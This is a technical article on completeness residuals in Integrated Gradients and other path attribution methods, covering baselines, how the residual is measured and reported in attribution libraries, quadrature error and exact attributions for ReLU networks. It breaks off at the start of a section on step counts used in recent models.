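# Completeness residuals in gradient-path attribution, and what completeness means when the baseline is random

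## Path attributions, baselines and the completeness property

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output for a single input by giving each feature of that input a number, its attribution, as its share of the output or of a change in the output. The features may be pixels, words or entries in a credit record. Path attribution methods compute these numbers by adding up the model's gradient along a path from a comparison input, the baseline, to the input being explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, Integrated Gradients (IG). Part of IG's appeal is that its attributions add up exactly to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

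Attribution is narrower than explanation in general. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish it from causal analysis, which asks how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Gradient-based attributions answer that question only under assumptions that, in their view, researchers rarely state and data satisfy even more rarely. A large attribution to a patient's blood pressure describes the model's arithmetic and does not predict the effect of lowering the blood pressure.

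### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The gradient of a model gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model these rates are the coefficients, and analysts routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. Multiplying each component of a neural network's gradient by the corresponding feature value is an obvious first attempt at attribution.

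The gradient method fails where the model saturates. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives x an attribution of 0, even though the output has risen by 1 and only x can account for the rise.

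Switching features off one at a time does not help much either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output is flat once the inputs sum to more than 1. With both inputs at 1, the gradient is zero, and resetting either input to 0 changes nothing because the other keeps the output at its maximum. Large networks behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a baseline image is blended into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and barely changes as the blend nears the full photograph.

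### A baseline and a straight path

IG collects slopes over the whole journey instead of reading them off at the end. Write F for the model, x for the input and x' for the baseline. The point x' + α(x − x') travels in a straight line from the baseline, at α = 0, to the input, at α = 1. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The integral is the average slope of the output in feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves from baseline to input. In the one-feature example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full rise in the output. For the network with two inputs and a baseline of (0,0), the same calculation gives each input an attribution of ½.

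The baseline represents the absence of any contribution from the features. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding vector for text. They advise choosing a baseline at which the output is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the output itself. Where that is impossible or unnatural, the attributions describe a shift from the baseline output. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather and Earth-system models, uses the climatological mean of each field as its baseline. A positive attribution then means that a feature pushed the prediction up relative to the model's output for average conditions.

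Because of the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ), a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model with an all-zero baseline and a patient whose blood sugar is 0. The reading would be fatal, but IG would give it no importance.

Nothing forces the path to be straight. Let γ(α) be any reasonably smooth path with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x. The general path attribution is

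Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ'(α) dα

where γᵢ'(α) is the speed at which feature i moves along the path. On the straight line that speed is the constant xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which comes out of the integral and leaves the IG formula.

The example from here on is F = x₁·x₂, with input (2,3) and baseline (0,0). The straight path is (2α, 3α), and the output along it is 2α × 3α = 6α². The slope in x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the path, so its average is 3/2 and the attribution of x₁ is 2 × 3/2 = 3. The slope in x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α on the path, so its average is 1 and the attribution of x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions (3,3) sum to 6, which equals F(2,3) − F(0,0).

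### Why the sum comes out right

The proof takes a few lines and works for every path. Let g(α) = F(γ(α)) be the output along the path, an ordinary function of one variable. By the chain rule, its slope is

g'(α) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ'(α)

Each term of this sum is exactly what the path formula integrates for one feature. Adding the attributions therefore means integrating g', and the fundamental theorem of calculus does the rest:

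Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x')

In the running example g(α) = 6α² and g'(α) = 12α. Each feature supplies 6α of that slope, and 6α integrates to 3.

The argument needs g, the output along the path, to be absolutely continuous. This means that g has no jumps and that its change over any interval equals the integral of its slope. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a model that is continuous and "differentiable almost everywhere", which is slightly too loose. The Cantor function meets both conditions and has slope zero almost everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1. IG would give its single feature an attribution of 0 for an output change of 1.

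No one builds networks out of Cantor functions, and ReLU networks meet the condition comfortably. Along a straight line, the output of a network of linear layers and ReLUs consists of finitely many straight pieces that meet end to end. At the corners the slope does not exist, but a handful of isolated points has no effect on an integral. (A model whose output jumps is another matter.)

IG can be undefined when the path runs along a crease of the model, where the model is not differentiable, instead of crossing it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of F = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), where the partial derivatives do not exist at any point of the straight path. Software still returns numbers because backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, uses a fixed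 convention for the slope of ReLU at zero. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) proved that, for a wide class of functions that includes ReLU networks, integrating what backpropagation returns along a line segment recovers the exact difference between the outputs at its ends, so the convention does not change the total.

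The max example makes their result easy to check. The function can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If the software assigns ReLU a slope s between 0 and 1 at zero, the computed gradient is (s, 1 − s) everywhere on the path. The attributions are then s and 1 − s, which sum to 1 for any s, but the split between the two features depends only on the software's convention.

### Other names, and why anyone wanted it

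Completeness is older than IG and has several names. In cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain among players, it is called efficiency, meaning that the players' shares add up to the whole gain. Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the activation of each neuron with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) treats the three terms as names for one property.

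In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduce SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory, and call its completeness property local accuracy. They write it as F(x) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ, where the φᵢ are the attributions and φ₀ is the reference output from which they are measured. This reference is the output at one chosen input for DeepLIFT and for IG with a fixed baseline, whereas for SHAP it is an expected output, the prediction one would make without knowing any of the features.

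Sundararajan and colleagues wanted completeness as a check that an attribution is comprehensive. They thought it mattered most when people use the model's numeric score and not just its top label, such as when a model sets insurance premiums from credit features. A customer who asks why a premium is high can then get a list of amounts that add up to a known total. Their chemistry experiment also relies on completeness. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms account for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%, and these percentages would mean little if the attributions had no fixed sum.

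Completeness also fixes the saturation failure. When the baseline and the input differ in a single feature, IG gives every unchanged feature zero attribution, so by completeness the changed feature receives the entire change in the output.

### Many methods are complete

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. In the running example, if the path moves x₁ from 0 to 2 and then x₂ from 0 to 3, the attributions are (0,6), because the output doesn't change while x₂ is 0. Moving x₂ first gives (6,0), and the curved path (2α, 3α²) gives (2,4). All three pairs sum to 6.

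*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes a family of methods that change the path or the reference point but keep completeness, including paths through blurred versions of an image and paths that avoid regions of high gradient. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) bends the path to follow a causal graph, and the completeness proof still holds unchanged. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the features can switch from baseline to input. For x₁·x₂, the average of (0,6) and (6,0) happens to match IG. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), IG gives the whole change of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

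Some complete methods involve no integral. In the running example, multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input gives (6,6), which sums to twice the correct total because this method counts the product's change once for each factor. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) deals with this double counting in RelP, a method that treats parts of a language model as linear and needs no numerical integration. RelP halves the gradient wherever it passes through the multiplication in a gated layer, which restores completeness. Ancona and colleagues show that the form of DeepLIFT they study, which has no such correction, is not complete on a product of two ReLUs, although IG is.

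Singling out IG requires axioms beyond completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods combine completeness with a few other properties, such as linearity and zero attribution for features the model ignores, and that IG is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the claim about path methods false as stated. It relies on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand grows, whereas a network's output can rise or fall as its inputs increase. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if no feature lowers the output as it moves from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved four characterisations of IG. First, among methods that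 use a single path along which no feature reverses direction, only IG treats symmetric features alike and is unaffected by changes of unit, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius. Second, IG is the only attribution method that satisfies completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity and this invariance to units, and also divides the output in proportion to the features when the output depends only on their sum. Third, for smooth models, only IG combines completeness, linearity and zero attribution for ignored features with a rule that a steeper slope never gives a feature less attribution per unit of change. Fourth, only IG splits a product of powers according to the exponents and extends that rule continuously to functions with a Taylor series. The exponents in x₁·x₂ are equal, so the rule divides an output of 6 into 3 and 3.

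### Two questions

Everything so far concerns exact integrals and a single, fixed baseline. In practice, a computer approximates each integral by adding up gradients evaluated at a limited number of points on the path, so the computed attributions for the running example may not sum to 6.

The other question is what the attributions should add up to when the baseline is random. Moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,1) changes the attributions to 2 and 3, which sum to 5, because the output starts at F(1,1) = 1 and has less far to rise. Expected Gradients averages IG over baselines drawn at random, usually from the training data. For example, half of the draws could be (0,0) and half (1,1), and these two baselines give different sums.

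## How the residual is measured and reported

The completeness residual is the output change minus the sum of the computed attributions. Write Âᵢ for the attribution that the computer returns for feature i, as opposed to the exact integral Aᵢ. For a fixed baseline the residual is

r = F(x) − F(x') − Σᵢ Âᵢ

A positive residual means that the attributions fall short of the output change, and a negative one means that they overshoot it.

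Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by cutting the path into m equal steps and averaging the gradients at the end of each step. With ten steps, the sampled values of α are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Their average is 0.55, but the true average along the path is 0.5. In the running example, x₁·x₂ at (2,3), each attribution is therefore 3.3 instead of 3. The attributions sum to 6.6 and the output changes by 6, so the residual is −0.6.

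### Absolute, relative and averaged forms

The absolute residual |r| is in the units of the model's output. An error of 0.6 is small if the output rises by 40 and useless if the output is a probability. Most people therefore divide by the output change:

|r| / |F(x) − F(x')|

In the example this gives 0.6/6, or 10%. The trouble starts when the outputs at the input and the baseline are nearly equal. Keep the same input and the same ten steps, but move the baseline to (1, 5.9), where the output is 5.9:

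| Baseline | Exact attributions | Computed attributions | Output change | Residual | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 and 3 | 3.3 and 3.3 | 6 | −0.6 | 10% |
| (1, 5.9) | 4.45 and −4.35 | 4.305 and −4.495 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 290% |

With the second baseline, each attribution is off by about 3%, compared with 10% for the first, and the absolute residual is half as large. But the relative residual is 29 times as large, because the two attributions nearly cancel and the residual is divided by a number close to zero.

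A single large relative residual can distort an average. The mean of 10% and 290% is 150%, which is far from the value for either baseline. Averaging the signed residuals understates the error, because −0.6 and 0.29 partly cancel. The usual summary over N examples is the mean absolute residual, (1/N) Σⱼ |rⱼ|, which is 0.445 here.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, report the mean absolute residual for an image classifier trained to recognise bird species. They measure it in logits, the raw class scores that the classifier turns into probabilities. The mean was 1.483 logits (19.3% relative) with 10 steps, 0.411 (5.3%) with their default of 50, and 0.101 (1.3%) with 200. They do not define the denominator of the percentages, but dividing each mean by its percentage gives about 7.7 logits, so a typical output change was probably about that large.

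Their figures also show that the error varied widely around the mean. At 10 steps the standard deviation was 1.346, nearly as large as the mean, so the error on some images must have been far above 1.5 logits. The standard errors imply a sample of about 58 images. They also kept only images that the model classified correctly with more than 60% confidence, which probably removed many cases with a small output change.

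Language models need a further step, because they write an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each token has its own score and its own attributions, so a 16-token answer has 16 residuals. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, combines them in a mass-weighted ratio:

Σₜ |rₜ| / Σₜ |Fₜ(x) − Fₜ(x')|

Here t runs over the generated tokens and Fₜ is the score of token t. If the two rows of the table were two tokens, the ratio would be (0.6 + 0.29)/(6 + 0.1), or about 15%. The formula averages the relative residuals, weighting each token in proportion to its output change, so the token at 290% gets 1/61 of the weight.

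Because of the weighting, a token whose score barely moves can have bad attributions without affecting the ratio much. The ratio still becomes very large if every score barely moves. It can also exceed 100%, which Nguyen observed at very low step counts, where a coarse sum overshoots the output change. Nguyen plots the median ratio across questions with the interquartile range, so a few extreme questions don't inflate the summary as they would inflate a mean.

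### What the software returns

Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch models, uses the opposite sign. Its "convergence delta" is the sum of the attributions minus the output change, so the ten-step example has a residual of −0.6 and a delta of +0.6. Captum evaluates the same model output at both ends of the path and returns one delta per example. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, the method defaults to 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a summation rule with unevenly spaced points. It returns the delta only if the user asks for it.

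Seldon's alibi library has the same two defaults for TensorFlow models and attaches deltas to every explanation. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* uses the same formula as Captum, so the sign is also the same. But the delta is wrong for a common kind of classifier, one whose single output p is the probability of the positive class. When the user names class 1 as the target, the attributions correctly add up to the change in p, but the code flips the sign of p at both the baseline and the input before computing the delta. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the attributions are exact, they sum to 0.7, and the delta is 0.7 − (−0.9 + 0.2) = 1.4 when it should be 0. For class 0 it is −1.4. Users explaining such a model with this code are better off computing the residual themselves.

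Google's hosted service, Vertex Explainable AI, returns a field called approximationError. Google Cloud describes it as a comparison between the sum of the attributions and the difference between the two outputs, and advises users to consider changing their configuration if it exceeds 0.05. Neither that guide nor the field description in Google Cloud's *google.cloud.aiplatform v1.types.Attribution* gives a formula, so a user cannot tell whether 0.05 is an amount of output or a fraction of the output change. The service also returns the attributions and both outputs, which is enough to work out the signed residual directly. (With several baselines, it averages their outputs.)

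Google Cloud also suggests that the user may need a different baseline if the outputs at the input and the baseline differ by less than 0.05. More steps would not help, since the number of steps does not affect this difference. If approximationError is a fraction, this check catches cases in which its denominator is close to zero, but it misses some, such as the second baseline in the table, which has an output change of 0.1. The significance of the threshold also depends on the scale of the output. A gap of 0.05 is noticeable in a probability but negligible in a house price in dollars.

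The number 0.05 resembles the tolerance in the original IG paper. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral "within 5%", and they recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output and adding steps if the two disagree. They don't say what the 5% is a percentage of. This hardly matters for a probability that rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, because an error of 0.05 is then about 5% of the change. If the probability only rises to 0.2, the same error is 25% of the change.

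Their step counts are harder to apply elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model, which they call highly nonlinear. Google Cloud recommends starting at 50 and allows at most 100, though Gaussian quadrature usually needs fewer points than the plain sum in the original paper. Google Cloud deprecated the service on March 16, 2026 and will shut it down a year later. A step count alone does not guarantee a small error. The 50-step default of Zhang and colleagues falls inside the original range but still leaves an average error slightly above 5%.

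### The same output on both sides

A residual is meaningful only if the attributions and the output change refer to the same quantity. For a classifier, that quantity could be the logit or the probability, among others. Suppose the logit in a two-class model rises from 0 to 3, so the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95. Exact attributions of the logit sum to 3. Subtracting that sum from the change in probability gives a residual of −2.55, which adding integration steps will not remove.

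Changing the output being attributed also changes how the attributions rank the tokens, not just their scale. Nguyen attributed the logit, the probability and the log-probability of the same generated tokens and compared how they ranked the tokens of the prompt. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Unlike the logit, the log-probability depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. Papers that report a residual should therefore name the output, and readers should not compare a residual of 0.4 logits in one paper with a residual of 0.05 in probability in another.

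### The true end points of the path

The output change must also be the difference between the outputs at the path's actual start and end. This is easy to get wrong when part of the input stays fixed. In one experiment, Nguyen attributes a token only to the prompt and keeps the already generated text at its real values along the whole path. The path therefore starts from a zeroed prompt followed by the real generated text. If the starting output came from a run with all inputs zeroed, the effect of the generated text would appear in the residual.

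The baseline may come from a second model. Zhang and colleagues use Rectified Flow, a generative model that learns to move random noise gradually towards realistic images. They run the flow backwards from the image they want to explain and use the noise-like point where it ends as the baseline, so each image has its own. They then run the flow forwards, store the points along the way and add up the classifier's gradients between them.

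The forward run does not end exactly at the original image because the solver makes small errors. Zhang and colleagues replace the last stored point with the true image before summing, and they measure the change in the classifier's output between the recovered start point and that image. Without the replacement, the residual would include the difference between the classifier's outputs for the true image and the last stored point. Using a black image or a fresh sample of noise as the start point would cause the same problem, because the path never visits either.

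With both endpoints of the path included, the residual measures only the error from approximating the integral with a finite sum, not the quality of the learned flow. A badly trained flow would lead back to a strange start point, but with enough steps the attributions would still add up to the change in output between that point and the input.

### Raw attributions, before any editing

Before displaying attributions, analysts often take absolute values, set negative values to zero, or rescale everything so that the largest is 1. Each of these edits changes the sum. The exact attributions for the second baseline in the table are 4.45 and −4.35, which add up to the correct 0.1. Their absolute values add up to 8.8, and setting the negative one to zero gives a total of 4.45. Zhang and colleagues sometimes take absolute values for their pictures, but they compute the residual from the signed,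 unnormalised scores.

Setting Captum's multiply_by_inputs option to false has a similar effect, because it leaves out the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) and returns only the average slopes. In the running example, these are 3/2 and 1, which sum to 2.5. Comparing that sum with the output change of 6 gives a residual of 3.5, even if the integration is exact.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a genomics library, documents a case where the editing is easy to miss. It explains a model that predicts where a protein binds to DNA, using DeepLIFT/SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several reference sequences. Captum's deltas for 20 references were all smaller than 0.0000003 in size. Geneticists usually apply a correction to such attributions, because the presence of one DNA letter at a position rules out the other three. When the tutorial passed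 this correction to Captum as a custom function, the deltas jumped to between −2.3 and −3.8. Captum applies custom functions first and computes the delta afterwards. The attributions were fine, and tangermeme's own code, which checks the sum before the correction, produced the same ones.

### Two controls

When a residual is large, the first thing to check is the code. A linear model F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + c is a good test because its gradient is the same everywhere, so even a single step should yield the exact attributions wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). Any residual beyond rounding error indicates a bug, such as a wrong baseline or integration weights that don't add up to 1. Nguyen ran this control after finding large residuals in a language model. The code recovered the exact attributions with a relative deviation below 0.00001, which rules out the simpler mistakes.

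A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the linear control can't detect code that evaluates the gradient at the wrong points. A program that used only the gradient at the input would get every linear model right but would wrongly return (6,6) for x₁·x₂. A test on a nonlinear function with known attributions can detect this error. Zhang and colleagues used a sum of sines, for which each feature's exact attribution with a zero baseline is sin(xᵢ), and compared the attributions one by one.

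The example on Captum's home page is effectively a linear control. It explains a small ReLU network and prints deltas of about 0.00000024 and −0.00000048. The hidden layer has no constant terms and the baseline is zero, so every ReLU that is on at the input is on along the entire path, and the gradient never changes. Each delta equals the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers at the magnitude of the attribution total. Real networks usually give larger deltas, so these values are not a normal standard for IG.

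The other control tests for rounding error by repeating a few examples in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, with the same baseline and the same points on the path. If the residual does not change, rounding is not the cause. Large language models often run in 16-bit formats to save memory, and Nguyen used bfloat16. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so storing a logit of about 20 can shift it by up to 0.06. If the logit changes by only 1 between baseline and input, rounding at the two ends alone could account for several per cent of that change. Nguyen's linear control almost certainly did not run in bfloat16, whose rounding errors reach about 0.4%, so it does not show how much rounding adds to the language model's residuals.

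## Error from adding up finitely many gradients

If the model is smooth, the baseline is fixed, and the code passes both controls, the only remaining source of the residual is quadrature error, which comes from replacing the path integral with a sum over finitely many points.

Suppose the computer evaluates the gradient at m points on the straight path, α₁ to αₘ, and gives point k the weight wₖ, which is 1/m in the plain sum. The computed attribution of feature i is then

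Âᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × Σₖ wₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + αₖ(x − x'))

Now add these up over the features. At each point, the terms for all the features sum to g'(αₖ), the slope of the output along the path, by the same chain rule that proves completeness. The attributions therefore sum to Σₖ wₖ g'(αₖ). The output change is the exact integral of g', so the residual is

r = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα − Σₖ wₖ g'(αₖ)

The residual equals the error in numerically integrating one function of one variable, regardless of how many features the input has. This holds only if every feature uses the same integration points and weights and the model's output doesn't jump along the path.

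In the running example, x₁·x₂ at (2,3) with baseline (0,0), the slope along the path is g'(α) = 12α. The right-hand sum, the end-of-step rule that left a residual of −0.6 earlier, gives

(1/m) × Σₖ 12k/m = 6 + 6/m

The residual is −6/m, or −0.06 with a hundred steps. The slope rises along the path, so its value at the end of each step is higher than its average over that step. The left-hand sum uses the slope at the start of each step, so its residual is +6/m. The midpoint rule uses the slope at the middle of each step, which equals the average because the slope rises linearly. The rule is therefore exact for any m, and even a single gradient, taken at (1, 1.5), gives the correct attributions (3, 3).

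### How fast the error shrinks

Two other rules are common. The trapezoid rule averages the left-hand and right-hand sums, which requires m + 1 gradients. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, Captum's default, uses m points, with positions and weights that integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly.

The running example is too easy to show how the better rules differ, but its square, F = (x₁·x₂)², is harder. Along the path, the output rises from 0 to 36, and its slope is 144α³.

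| Rule | Residual, 10 steps | Residual, 20 steps | Error for a smooth slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand | 6.84 | 3.51 | shrinks as 1/m |
| Right-hand | −7.56 | −3.69 | shrinks as 1/m |
| Trapezoid | −0.36 | −0.09 | shrinks as 1/m² |
| Midpoint | 0.18 | 0.045 | shrinks as 1/m² |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0 | 0 | shrinks faster than any power of 1/m |

Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the left-hand and right-hand sums and quarters that of the trapezoid and midpoint rules. Gauss–Legendre is exact here with two points. The 1/m² rates require the slope g' to be twice continuously differentiable, and the Gauss–Legendre rate requires it to be infinitely differentiable.

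For the left-hand and right-hand sums, the error is about half the difference between the slopes at the two ends of the path, divided by m. A saturated network is often steep near the baseline and flat at the input. The right-hand sum then tends to fall short of the output change, which leaves a positive residual.

A firm bound is possible if the gradient cannot change too abruptly. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, give one for the right-hand sum. They assume that the gradient is Lipschitz along the path, meaning that for some constant L, moving a distance d changes the gradient by at most L × d. If Δ = x − x' is the displacement from baseline to input and ‖Δ‖ is its length, then

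|r| ≤ L‖Δ‖² / (2m)

At a point a fraction s of the path before the end of its step, the gradient differs from the sampled one by at most L‖Δ‖s, so the slope along the path differs by at most L‖Δ‖²s. Within a step, s runs from 0 to 1/m and averages 1/(2m), which gives the bound L‖Δ‖²/(2m). In the running example, L is 1 and ‖Δ‖² is 4 + 9 = 13, so the bound is 6.5/m, slightly above the true error of 6/m.

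The bound grows with the square of the distance, so a baseline twice as far away may need four times as many steps. Users can seldom calculate the number of steps from the bound, since L is rarely known for a real network. Niwarthana and colleagues do not know it for their network, which predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genetic variants. Their path runs through the genotypes of real people in the training data, and they are careful not to claim that this lowers the error. The bound depends on how smooth the model is along the path, and the model is not necessarily smoother along a path near real data.

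*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) bounds the error of each feature separately for a network with one layer and a softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU. Along a straight path, the network's slope in each feature either only rises or only falls, so the left-hand and right-hand sums lie on either side of the exact attribution. For x₁ in the running example, they are 3 − 3/m and 3 + 3/m. The error is at most the gap between the two sums, which can be computed from the gradients at the two ends of the path. In a deep network, the slope can rise and fall several times, and both sums may then err in the same direction.

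### Why ReLU networks are different

Along a straight line, the gradient of a ReLU network is constant except where a ReLU switches on or off, where it jumps. The faster rates in the table assume a smooth slope, so they don't apply here. A step without a jump adds no error under any of the evenly spaced rules. A step with a jump can add an error as large as the jump divided by m, or half that for the midpoint and trapezoid rules, because the samples don't determine where in the step the jump occurs. The error of all these rules is therefore of order 1/m, and Gauss–Legendre loses its advantage for the same reason.

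The saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how erratic the error can be. With baseline 0 and input 5, the slope g' is 5 over the first fifth of the path, until the output reaches 1, and 0 over the rest.

| Rule | Residual, 6 steps | Residual, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand | −0.667 | −0.250 |
| Right-hand | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Midpoint | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Trapezoid | −0.250 | −0.042 |

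With six steps, the right-hand sum has a smaller error than the trapezoid rule. Doubling the steps does not reduce the error of the right-hand or midpoint sums. A real network has many smaller jumps whose errors partly cancel, so the trapezoid rule may still be more accurate on average, but not necessarily on a particular image.

One way to recover smoothness is to replace each ReLU in the trained network with a softplus. For their one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues show that the number of steps sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the sharpness of the softplus, so fewer steps suffice for a smoother function. They saw the same pattern in random networks with five and ten hidden layers, though they measured this for an extension of IG that scores pairs of features. However, the attributions then add up to the change in the smoothed network's output, which differs slightly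 from the change in the original network's output.

Many newer networks, including most language models, already use smooth activations. But a smooth curve can still bend sharply, and the error shrinks at the faster rates only once the steps are narrower than the bends.

### Exact attributions for ReLU networks

Since the gradient of a ReLU network is constant between jumps, finding all the jumps is enough to compute the integral exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, do this with an algorithm called ExactLine, which works through the network layer by layer:

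1. Start with the straight segment from baseline to input. A linear layer, with or without constant terms, turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it requires no cuts.
2. At a ReLU layer, the value entering each unit changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it crosses zero at most once. If the value goes from q to r, the crossing lies at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. Cut the segment at every crossing that falls between its ends.
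3. Within each piece no ReLU in this layer switches, so the layer again produces a straight segment. Pass each piece on to the next layer and repeat. Linear maps preserve ratios along a line, which makes it easy to locate each new cut on the original path.
4. After the last layer, evaluate the gradient once in each piece. Multiply each component by the distance its feature moves across the piece, and add up the results.

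In the saturating example, the value entering the ReLU goes from 1 to −4, so it crosses zero 1/5 of the way along the path. The slope is 1 on the first piece, where x moves by 1, and 0 on the second, where x moves by 4. Two gradients, one from each piece, are therefore enough to give the exact attribution, 1 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 1.

ExactLine cuts the path wherever any ReLU switches, whether or not the output bends there. Cutting only at bends in the output could miss places where the slopes in two features change by opposite amounts, because the output can stay straight there.

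The algorithm also handles max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window. It cuts the path wherever a different value becomes the largest. The algorithm took seconds on medium-sized networks but, mainly because of max-pooling, more than an hour on large ones trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. It does not cover smooth activations.

Sotoudeh and Thakur had exact attributions to compare against, so they could test the usual advice to add steps until the attributions sum to the output change. They used three convolutional networks and every test image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with a black baseline. For each image, they used the completeness check to set the number of steps, then measured the relative error of the left-hand sum. In a second experiment, they counted how many steps each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact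 attributions.

| Network | Error when completeness chose the steps | Left-hand steps for 5% | Right-hand steps for 5% | Trapezoid steps for 5% | Pieces in the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convsmall | 25% | 137 | 139 | 92 | 2,583 |
| convmedium | 24% | 150 | 148 | 92 | 3,579 |
| convbig | 45% | 269 | 278 | 223 | 14,065 |

All the figures are averages over images. The step counts leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps, so the true averages are higher. By these averages, the trapezoid rule needed 17% to 39% fewer steps than the left-hand sum, but for every network it was less accurate on some images.

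Errors of 24% to 45% are large for attributions that had passed the completeness check. This may be partly because the check was loose, since Sotoudeh and Thakur do not say how closely the sums had to match. Some attributions may also have passed by chance. As m grows, the residual of a ReLU network can switch between positive and negative, so a search that stops at the first match may stop at a coincidence. Sotoudeh and Thakur found cases where five samples gave a very accurate result and four or six gave a poor one. In the second experiment they therefore required the error to stay within 5% for up to five more samples, but they describe no such safeguard for the completeness check.

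### A zero residual with the wrong attributions

Even a perfect match at every step count would not show that the attributions are accurate. The residual is the sum of the errors in the individual features, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

For F = x₁² − x₂², with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the gradient at α is (2α, −2α). The two components cancel and F stays at 0 along the whole path, so the residual is 0 for every rule and every m. The exact attributions are (1,−1), but the right-hand sum gives 1 + 1/m and −(1 + 1/m). Both are too large in magnitude, by 100% with one step and by 10% with ten.

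Errors can cancel more when an input has many features. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If their attribution errors were equal in size and random in sign, the residual would typically be about 1/55 of the sum of the errors' absolute values. With a residual of 1% of the output change, those absolute values could then add up to more than half of the output change. Real errors are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how much error can cancel out of the residual.

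A better test is to double the number of steps and compare the attributions feature by feature. In the example they move from (2,−2) to (1.5,−1.5), so they have not settled. *GNN-VIEW* includes a test of this kind using Pearson's correlation between the attributions at m and 2m steps, which detects changes in their pattern but not in their overall scale. Here the correlation would be 1 and the residual is 0, so both checks would pass, but comparing the values themselves shows that the attributions shrank by 25%.

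### How many steps recent models needed

Published step counts range from 4 to 1,000, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers use different criteria for "enough".

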